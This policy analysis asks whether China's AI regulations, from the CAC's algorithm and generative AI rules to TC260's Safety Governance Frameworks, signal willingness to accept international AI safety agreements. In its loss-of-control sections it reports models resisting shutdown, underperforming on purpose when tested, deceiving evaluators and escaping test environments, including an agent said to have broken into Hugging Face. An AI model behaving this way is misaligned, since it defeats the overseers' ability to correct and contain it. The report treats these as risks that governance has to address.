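# Does China's domestic AI regulation show that it would accept international AI safety agreements?

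## China's AI rules and what they could reveal

China was one of the first countries to regulate artificial intelligence with binding national rules. It has no single AI law, but since 2022 its regulators have introduced separate regulations for the algorithms that choose what people see online, for synthetic images and voices, and for chatbots. Since 2024 a national standards committee has also published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding yearly document that lists the risks Chinese experts see in AI. One of these risks is loss of control, when humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

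Governments and researchers who want an international agreement on the risks of advanced AI need to know whether China would accept one. There is little direct evidence of what Chinese leaders want, so analysts look for clues in China's record of domestic AI regulation, which is long, detailed and public. How much they can learn from it depends on who wrote the documents, how binding they are and which agreement is in question.

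### Who writes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, led the drafting of the binding rules. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a profile by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, traces the CAC to an office that China's cabinet, the State Council, set up in 2011 to manage online content. That office was part of the Communist Party's propaganda system. The CAC is now under the party's Central Committee and uses one name for state business and another for party business. Its director in 2022 was also a deputy head of the propaganda department. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its work to cybersecurity, data and privacy.

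The CAC seldom acts alone. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security co-signed its rules on algorithms and on synthetic media. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, from mid-2026, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, writes that the leadership reacted to ChatGPT by quietly asking the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across ministries. That agency has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles diplomacy, and its arms control department coordinates the ministry's AI work. Most of the officials who draft the domestic rules would therefore not negotiate a treaty, and Sheehan doubts that the CAC has much experience of technical talks with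 foreign governments.

Technical detail comes from TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, which works under the CAC and publishes the Framework. According to Hong's undated slides, hosted by Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the committee dates from 2002 and has a chair from the CAC's party office, vice-chairs from other ministries and more than 650 member organisations. The CAC still has close ties to the committee. A CAC deputy director addressed the opening session of TC260's spring 2026 meeting in Zhuhai, according to the agenda published by SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards.

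People outside the government have more influence over China's AI rules than the party's reputation suggests. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan argues that top leaders occasionally give guidance on priorities, but mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers do the most to shape the rules. In 2020 a magazine article showed how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders into dangerous work, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how regulation reflected the outcry within a year. Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a bland substitute for "deepfakes", and *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how the term ended up in the title of the final rules. Companies also help write guidance. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant are among the drafters of TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to using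 AI safely.

This openness makes the documents richer but harder to attribute. A warning in a TC260 text may be the considered view of the leadership, which alone can commit China to an international agreement, or it may be the view of a professor whom the committee consulted and nobody overruled.

### What force each document has

Chinese rules form a ladder. Laws from the national legislature stand at the top, among them the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Regulations of the State Council come next, and below them "departmental rules", which ministries issue and which are legally binding. The AI regulations belong on this third rung, where a legal database, in China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022), places the algorithm rules. (There is a wrinkle: DigiChina points out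 that the CAC's status as a party body leaves some doubt about whether its rules technically qualify.)

The written penalties are light. DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), gives a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) and a temporary ban on posting new information for companies that refuse to correct a breach. But the CAC also enforces laws that rank above these rules, and in 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi $1.2 billion under three of them, so companies have good reason to take its lesser rules seriously too.

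Technical standards rank lower. Companies must follow those with the prefix GB, while those marked GB/T are recommendations. Of four standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025, only the one on labelling AI-made content is mandatory, according to *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions.

The lowest tier consists of opinions, notices, practice guides and the Framework. Companies are not legally required to follow the Framework. In announcing the 2025 edition, the CAC described it as a "technical document" of TC260, according to the translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

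Guidance can later become a formal standard or a mandatory rule, though. Four months after the first Framework, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second Framework, it called for organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, take this as a reason to treat the Framework as a preview of later standards and possibly of regulation. But each item moves forward separately, so a mandatory labelling rule is no evidence that the warning about loss of control will also become mandatory.

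The six instruments that matter most here are these, with the date on which each regulation took effect or each Framework appeared:

| Date | Instrument | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC and three other bodies | Binding |
| 10 January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis (synthetic text, images, audio and video) | CAC and two ministries | Binding |
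| 15 August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI services | CAC with other bodies | Binding |
| 9 September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Guidance |
| 15 September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260, with the national computer emergency response centre | Guidance |
| 14 September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Guidance |

China has continued to issue binding AI rules since 2023. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" method, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each application as it appears. Legal 500 lists AI agents and companion chatbots among the subjects of new rules in 2026.

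### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate precisely in these documents because it means both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" usually suggests accidents, misbehaving systems and catastrophe, while "security" suggests hackers, enemies and the state. *Anquan* covers all of these and, as Sheehan and Singer note, also extends to "content security", which in China means controlling politically sensitive material.

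Translators render the Chinese word 安全 as either "safety" or "security". The official English title of the first Framework uses "Safety", but China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, called it a framework on "artificial intelligence security". The PDF version of SESEC's report on the spring 2026 meeting of TC260, *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), says "AI Safety Takes Center Stage", while the web version, *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, says "AI Security" does. When Chinese research bodies released a set of industry commitments in July 2025, they used both English words for the Chinese one, as the bilingual text in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) shows.

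The documents themselves contain this ambiguity. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses *anquan* in its terms for national security, cybersecurity and "safety alignment", which is training meant to make a model internalise safety rules. The word also appears in the heading of a supply-chain passage that complains that certain countries use export controls to cut off chips and software.

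The number of times a document mentions *anquan* is therefore not evidence of concern about dangerous AI. It is better to check what a given passage is meant to protect, and from what. The algorithm rules, for instance, require an *anquan* assessment from services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. "Safety assessment" would be a correct translation, but it would mislead most English readers, because the requirement depends on a service's political reach and not on the power of its underlying model.

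### Three kinds of agreement

"Would China accept an AI safety agreement?" has no single answer, because the phrase covers commitments with very different price tags.

A shared declaration is the least demanding kind of international AI agreement. Governments sign a text saying that AI carries serious risks, or that humans should stay in control of it, and then each continues to act as it sees fit. A government that later ignores the text may be embarrassed, but it hasn't had to give up any capabilities or reveal any secrets.

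Exchanging information about incidents is riskier. Suppose that an AI agent in one country breaks out of its test environment and attacks computers in another. To give a useful warning, the first country would have to say what happened, which kind of system did it and which weakness it exploited. It would be admitting a failure to a rival, and might reveal how advanced the system was or where its own networks are vulnerable. Its government must also be able to make companies report such incidents.

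The most demanding kind of agreement is a verified limit, which restricts the development or use of AI and lets outsiders check compliance. The state gives up something it could otherwise have built, and lets foreigners or their instruments near its data centres, chips or models to confirm this. It also risks the other side cheating and pulling ahead.

A government can be eager for one kind of agreement, wary of another and opposed to a third, so evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to the others. Sheehan expects little from reciprocal promises for now. He thinks the most important steps will be domestic ones in both countries, with room for light coordination and for sharing methods of testing models.

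### When a domestic rule counts as a signal

A signal here is an act or text that is more likely if a government is willing to accept an agreement than if it is not. Its value as evidence depends on the difference between those two probabilities, not on how sincere or long the text is.

Suppose 40 out of 100 governments are willing to accept a particular agreement. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. An observer who knows nothing else about one of these governments should put the chance that it is willing at 40%.

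Now suppose that 80% of the willing governments would publish a document warning about the dangers of AI, and that 60% of the unwilling ones would too, because doing so pleases their scientists, improves their image abroad or helps their companies write standards. Then 32 willing and 36 unwilling governments would publish one. About 47% of those 68 governments are willing, compared with 40% of all the governments, so the document is only weak evidence of willingness.

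Suppose instead that the act requires a real sacrifice, so that only 40% of willing governments and 5% of unwilling ones would take it. Then 16 willing and 3 unwilling governments act, so a government that acts has a 16 in 19 chance of being willing, or about 84%. Although most willing governments never act, acting is far better evidence of willingness than publishing the document, which most of them do. Not acting is weaker evidence, because 24 of the 81 governments that don't act are willing, which lowers the estimate only from 40% to about 30%.

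Once a committee has started an annual series, willing and unwilling governments alike will probably let it continue. A later edition should therefore change the estimate only to the extent that its contents change in a way an unwilling government would have avoided. Treating three yearly editions of the same document as three independent pieces of evidence would wrongly raise the estimate from 40% to about 61%.

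A rule can also be expensive for companies without being evidence that China would accept an international agreement. Filtering political content may cost companies a great deal, but a government that wants control over speech would require it whether or not it cared about such an agreement. The rule is nearly as likely in either case, so it provides almost no evidence, however strictly officials enforce it. A binding restriction on training or releasing powerful models would be stronger evidence if it held back Chinese companies and didn't increase control over speech. Even that evidence would be incomplete, since a government may fear a technology and still prefer to manage it alone because it distrusts its rivals or dislikes foreign inspectors.

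Analysts disagree about how far apart the two probabilities are in China's case. Some think China's regulatory record reflects a government that worries about the dangers of AI, and that this worry makes an international agreement possible. Others think the record reflects industrial policy and information control, meaning state control over the political and social content that the public can see, make and share. They consider it little evidence of whether China would accept an agreement.

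## The case that the rules serve information control and growth

Sceptics base their argument on the binding rules, which show what officials were prepared to insist on. Most of the requirements concern material that the public can see or share. The rules also leave much unregulated, including AI models that their developers have not released.

### Recommendation algorithms

The 2022 provisions cover algorithms that rank, filter or recommend information online, and those that dispatch work, such as delivery orders (Article 2). In DigiChina's translation, Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a party slogan for uplifting and loyal content. Companies must keep databases for recognising unlawful information, delete what they find and report it to the authorities (Article 9). Front pages, pop-ups and lists of trending searches must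 promote mainstream values (Article 11), and news may come only from state-approved outlets (Article 13). Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate trending lists or use algorithms to sway public opinion, so in effect they may steer public attention only where the state wants it.

A separate chapter protects users and workers. People can switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a company has attached to them (Article 17). Companies may not push harmful content to minors or try to get them addicted (Article 18), must help older users avoid fraud (Article 19) and may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices (Article 21). Article 20 requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, the issue behind the outcry over delivery riders. These protections are substantial, although the final text dropped the draft's ban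 on discriminatory user tags.

The registry has a narrower purpose. It covers only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which also need a security assessment (Articles 24 and 27). Their providers must register within ten working days of launch and submit a description of the algorithm and their own assessment of it. A delivery company must treat its riders fairly, but that duty does not require it to register. Under Article 23, regulators must grade services by factors including influence on opinion, type of content, number of users and importance of the data.

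### Deep synthesis

The 2023 provisions extend this approach to synthetic media. In the English text from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) require services to keep to the "correct political direction" (Article 4). Providers must verify users' real identities, for instance by phone or identity card number, before letting them publish (Article 9). They must review both what users enter and what the system produces (Article 10), and rebut and report false information made with their tools (Article 11).

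Providers must also put an unobtrusive mark on all synthetic content (Article 16) and a conspicuous label on anything that could mislead the public, such as a swapped face or an imitated voice (Article 17). Nobody may remove the labels (Article 18). Anyone who edits another person's face or voice needs that person's consent (Article 14).

Labelling rules are weak evidence for either reading, because a government would want them even if it cared only about protecting families from scammers who clone voices, or only about protecting the party from forged speeches attributed to its leaders. The identity checks and the duty to rebut rumours are stronger evidence of the government's concern with public speech.

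### Generative AI

The growth motive is clearest in the rules on generative AI, because the CAC published a strict draft in April 2023 and a milder final text three months later. The table compares AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) with AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

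| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development as well as public services (Art. 2) | Services to the public in mainland China (Art. 2) |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers must take steps to improve accuracy (Art. 4) |
| Security assessment | All public services, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that can influence opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
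| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months (Art. 15) | Retrain it, with no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Include fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension (Art. 21) |

Officials kept the political requirements almost unchanged. Both versions cite the "core socialist values", the party's official list of twelve values, which includes patriotism and harmony. Both also prohibit calls for subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. Officials dropped demands that a chatbot developer could hardly have met, such as guaranteed accuracy. They also added provisions encouraging new applications, shared computing power, and domestic chips and software (Articles 5 and 6).

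The change of scope matters most for the dangers of advanced AI. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company can therefore train a powerful model and use it for its own research without any obligations under these measures, although general laws on data and cybersecurity still apply.

This exemption makes almost no difference to controlling speech, since a model that the public can't use doesn't spread rumours. But it would be a serious gap for a regulator worried about loss of control, because a model that deceives its developers or breaks out of a test environment may well do so before anyone decides to release it.

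### What companies test before release

The measures do not say how to carry out a security assessment. The method is in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that providers should follow when they register. Providers can run the tests themselves or hire an outside assessor. If they run the tests themselves, at least three responsible people must sign the report. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard with almost the same tests, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but its introduction gives registration and testing as its purpose.

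Both versions list 31 risks in five groups. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
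| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870. Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A second test checks when the model refuses to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of 300 that it should answer. The second set is meant to catch models that refuse to discuss anything sensitive. It must cover 13 topics, nine of which concern China itself, including its political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.

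Only three of the 31 risks on the list are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. Two more, "false and harmful information" and other illegal content, are broad enough to cover political content. The remaining three in the first group are terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography, which many democracies also restrict. More of the risks concern discrimination than politics. But the standard gives the first group more weight in its filtering rules, which require companies to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and only 100 for each kind of discrimination.

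None of the 31 risks is explicitly about a severe harm such as biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception by the model or loss of control. The ban on promoting terrorism comes closest, but a model can give accurate instructions for making a pathogen without promoting terrorism.

### The sceptics' argument

Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules. They describe privacy, discrimination and labour as supplementary concerns, and do not expect this order of priorities to change. They also judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

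In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang agrees that fear of losing control over public discourse has been the main reason for China's early activity in regulating AI. Her example is Toutiao, a news app. In 2018 the authorities had it removed from app stores for circulating inappropriate content. Its owner blamed the recommendation algorithm, and the authorities required the owner to add human oversight and align the app's content with socialist values.

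Zhang's more original claim is that the generative AI measures helped the industry by showing companies, investors and local governments that Beijing wanted it to grow. Laws can influence people through the information they convey as well as through punishment. She writes that these measures and various local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public". She points out that the Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little desire to regulate them strictly. American restrictions on chip exports and a weak economy made it even less willing to do so. Leniency may therefore give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

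Information control explains why China's rules are strict for services that can shape public opinion, and the wish for growth explains why they are looser elsewhere, so the two motives are compatible. Zhang herself describes China as the first country to require something like a licence before generative AI services launch, which does not sound lenient, but the requirement applies to those that can shape public opinion.

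A later decision by China's highest court also fits this pattern. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, under which a person harmed by a chatbot must show that the provider was at fault. However, the court's official commentary says that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

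Zhang's argument has limits as evidence about severe risks. It deals with the generative AI measures and local laws, and does not show that the earlier protections for delivery riders or consumers are empty. She expects leniency partly because harms such as job losses and discrimination had not yet threatened social and political stability. If Chinese leaders came to see powerful AI as such a threat, the same reasoning would predict strict rules. Zhang also warns that lax regulation could lead to accidents and even disasters, and calls for more international dialogue for that reason.

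### Rules since 2025

In March 2025, four agencies issued detailed measures on labelling AI-generated content. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* lists all three earlier sets of rules as part of its legal basis. The measures develop an existing duty and add little evidence beyond the deep synthesis provisions.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is a national law and so ranks well above the earlier rules on AI. Its article on AI promises state support for research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article leaves room for rules on severe risks but sets no test, threshold or limit. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of an article in the party newspaper *Guangming Daily*,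 likewise presents cybersecurity law as a way to safeguard AI's development.

The measures on human-like AI services are a bigger departure. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover systems that simulate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Such services may not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour or triggers extreme emotional reactions, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The measures also respond to the risk of emotional dependence, as Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) explains.

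These rules are good evidence that Chinese regulators also respond to psychological harm, especially to children, because a government that cared only about political speech would have had little reason to write them. But they still concern what a product does to its users. Geopolitechs noted that the December 2025 draft left out companies' in-house systems and products for users abroad, much as the generative AI measures did.

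### Could the same machinery serve safety?

The best reply to the sceptics is that the regulator's motives matter less than its capacity. To control content, the CAC has built a register of AI services, gained the right to question providers about their training data and algorithms, and set up a review at which companies must produce test results. Chinese companies are used to writing banks of test questions, updating them every month and meeting a pass mark. A regulator that wanted to test for dangerous capabilities could build on this system.

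But adding a few questions about weapons would not be enough. Suppose a company with a bank of exactly 2,000 questions included 50 on biological weapons. A model that answered all 50 dangerously and everything else perfectly would score about 97.5%, far above the pass mark of 90%. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but not for instructions that could kill thousands of people. The tests also measure a model's answers to questions, so regulators would need a different kind of test to find out whether it could break into a computer network or hide what it is doing from its developers. They would have to apply that test before release, to systems that are now exempt.

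There is little evidence that such a conversion has begun, and one change suggests that it hasn't. The 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The 2025 national standard leaves that sentence out. The drafters may have dropped it because a general call for caution is hard to check and TC260 had by then put similar warnings into the Framework. Even so, they could easily have turned the warning into a test instead.

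The 2025 version of the standard did add a requirement for companies to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Other work is also moving away from political content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark for large models that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers. In the same month, July 2026, TC260 invited organisations to help draft guidance on handling AI emergencies. These steps show that Chinese regulators can extend their existing system to new technical problems, but do not yet amount to a required test for severe harm.

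Outsiders can see little of companies' safety testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results that the researchers could match to a specific model, and nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have run many more tests, including some for dangerous capabilities. If so, the registration system has not made them publish the results.

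The most promising sign is a plan described in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a November news summary that draws on Bloomberg. China is reportedly preparing a broad set of safety standards, partly in response to the possibility that AI could escape human control. The standards would apply from the development stage, so they could cover models that the 2023 measures exempt. The reports give no timetable, and the standards' effect would depend largely on whether they were mandatory and whether companies had to apply them to models kept for internal use.

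## The case that the rules show concern about losing control of AI

Chinese experts wrote about AI escaping human control, mainly in the Framework, for two years before the reported plan for standards that begin at the development stage. Analysts who believe the concern is real first point to how TC260 rewrote the Framework's warning from one edition to the next.

### How the warning changed

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among 26 risks, under ethics, after discrimination and threats to the traditional social order. One sentence describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans". The official English text calls this a risk, but the Chinese wording is more tentative. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*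 (2026) translates it as a future that "could not be ruled out".

TC260 listed only one technical remedy for this risk, which was efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. These controls would help an operator whose power-grid software went wrong, but would do little about a system that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

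Perhaps more importantly, TC260 also suggested in the 2024 edition that AI systems be registered if their computing and reasoning capacities reach a threshold, which it did not specify. Unlike the CAC's existing register, this one would cover models because they are powerful.

A year later, in version 2.0, TC260 described a more abrupt scenario, in which AI might undergo "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" before competing with humanity for control (translated in Jiang 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Sudden leaps are harder to regulate than steady progress because tests that suited one model may be useless for its successor.

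TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Sheehan and Singer describe a new appendix that puts human control first. Under it, people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and there should be "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. A circuit breaker normally stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, while a one-click control lets an operator stop it by hand.

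TC260 had already named weapons misuse as a risk in 2024 and advised developers to keep sensitive material on weapons out of training data, although Sheehan and Singer count the risk among the additions of 2025. The 2025 edition added an explanation of the danger. Models learn from such broad data that they may absorb basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and terrorists could learn more through tools that let a model look up documents. The edition also contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open models, whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download. Flaws in an open model can spread to the products that others build on it, and criminals can retrain it for their own purposes.

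By September 2026, TC260 was citing industry reports of models that had kept working after users told them to shut down, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broken out of a test environment into real systems. In version 3.0, it now lists deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities, refusing instructions and obtaining unauthorised access among the defects of models. The preface warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in which models learn, optimise and improve themselves (recursive self-improvement), and says that whether the technology will outrun human prediction and control "demands attention and vigilance". Version 3.0 also calls for experts to work on shared norms for catastrophic risks. It names human survival among the things that governance must protect, which the equivalent passage of the 2024 edition did not.

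TC260 has also moved its warning about loss of control. In 2024 this was a speculative item at the end of the section on ethics. In 2026 its early symptoms appear in the first group of risks, near invented answers and hacking, although TC260 still treats a full escape from human control as a wider social risk. The change is moderate evidence of concern, mainly among technical experts. TC260 could have left the 2024 sentence alone if it only wanted the document to look respectable, but a conscientious committee with no special fear of AI would also have updated its list after a year of widely reported incidents.

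### From guidance to rules

The Framework has no legal force, which is the most obvious reason not to read much into it, but such guidance sometimes becomes binding rules. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Three subjects show how far guidance has turned into rules.

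| Subject | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-made content | September 2024 | TC260 calls for standards and regulations in version 1.0 |
| | January 2025 | TC260 drafts a list of the standards needed |
| | March 2025 | Four agencies issue the labelling measures |
| Grading of risks | 15 September 2025 | TC260 sets out principles in version 2.0 |
| | Ten days later | TC260 invites organisations to help draft a formal standard |
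| AI agents | May 2026 | The CAC and other bodies issue guidelines |
| | September 2026 | TC260 adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents to version 3.0 |

Labelling rules advanced fastest, but they are a poor guide to how the other measures will progress, because they continued an existing policy and burden developers far less than a limit on what they may build.

TC260's grading of risks is more directly relevant to dangerous models. It asks regulators to consider how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five resulting levels, from low to "extremely serious". Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather general and bureaucratic, and note that the drafters expect each sector's regulators to adapt it.

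Much will depend on how regulators combine the three factors. A very capable model used only by 50 of its developer's own researchers would score high on intelligence and low on scale. Averaging the factors could put it in the middle of the range, while going by the highest factor would put it near the top. The second method suits the risk of losing control better, because a system that breaks out of a laboratory doesn't need many users to do damage.

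The agent guidelines of May 2026 come closest to turning the warning into instructions. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as running programs or using online accounts. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data) and software flaws.

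These instructions concern what a system does, so the wish to censor content does not explain them well. Commercial prudence might explain them, since few businesses would buy an agent they couldn't stop. Guidelines also have less force than the binding rules, and an instruction to "improve" an ability gives inspectors no standard to check against. At a UN meeting in August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, said that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. A law could make the requirements binding and set a standard for inspectors, but Sun was describing research, and China has discussed a general AI law for years.

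### How high the concern reaches

The best evidence that the concern extends beyond TC260's experts is Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that China and other countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

Two months later TC260 repeated that list almost word for word in its principle on loss of control, and presented version 3.0 as a response to questions Xi had posed. Version 3.0 is therefore not independent of the speech as evidence, because a committee under the CAC would be expected to echo Xi whatever its members believed. The speech deserves more weight, because it made human control of AI a stated position of the only people who can commit China to an agreement.

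*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo updated on 13 October 2026, argues that China has signalled willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival and wants governments to stop its development. The memo cites a 2023 speech in which Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". It also quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has spoken of human extinction.

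The memo shows that such concern has existed for some time and in more than one office. It cannot show how the concern ranks against other aims, because MIRI collected only encouraging statements. The people quoted also differ greatly in authority. Zeng signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, which the Chinese government has never endorsed.

Chinese specialists who explained version 2.0 to domestic readers also treated loss of control as central. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing listed risks to keeping the technology under human control. Jiang reports that the CAC published Wang's commentary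 on its website. Such commentators are unlikely to criticise the document, so their praise is weak evidence. Their emphasis on loss of control is more informative, since they could have focused on jobs, fraud or political content instead.

The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in November 2026, when it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same post cautions that some may read the article as the journal's view and not as a change of policy, and that Qing does not call for slowing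 down.

China's leaders have a self-interested reason to be sincere about the risk of losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. A party that censors chatbots because it fears losing authority has the same reason to fear a system it cannot control. The sceptics could therefore be right about China's motives even if the party is truly worried about loss of control, although a party with those motives may care more about controlling AI at home than about limiting it everywhere.

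Chinese officials and commentators also tend to see the danger as coming from abroad. In July 2026 an agent made by the American company OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, an article on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan (2026) took the incident as evidence that loss of control is a real risk, and blamed America's market-led policy for giving too little attention to safety. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Fear of a rival's AI is a real security concern, but it can as easily lead a government to speed up its own AI development as to take more care over it.

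### Growth first

Every edition of the Framework gives priority to innovation. The principles of version 3.0 call innovative development the "first priority" in the same sentence that gives development and safety equal weight. Xi's speech similarly made innovation the first of its four points and risk the second.

This ordering does not refute the concern, because a government can fear a technology and still want more of it. But it does suggest that development would take priority if the two conflicted. Chinese officials have endorsed tests, alarms and emergency plans, which are compatible with rapid development, but have been much less receptive to slowing down. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slower pace as an attempt to hold China back.

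In an interview in 人民日报 (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, Zeng Yi said it would be better to slow down slightly and ensure safety than to rush humanity into disaster. The interview's publication there suggests that the idea is acceptable to discuss, but Chinese regulators have not adopted it.

The conflict between growth and control is clearest in open models. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, notes that three leading Chinese models of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, all have downloadable weights. Zhou presents this as a successful strategy that undercuts American companies on price. It also means the models' developers can't use a circuit breaker on copies that other people run.

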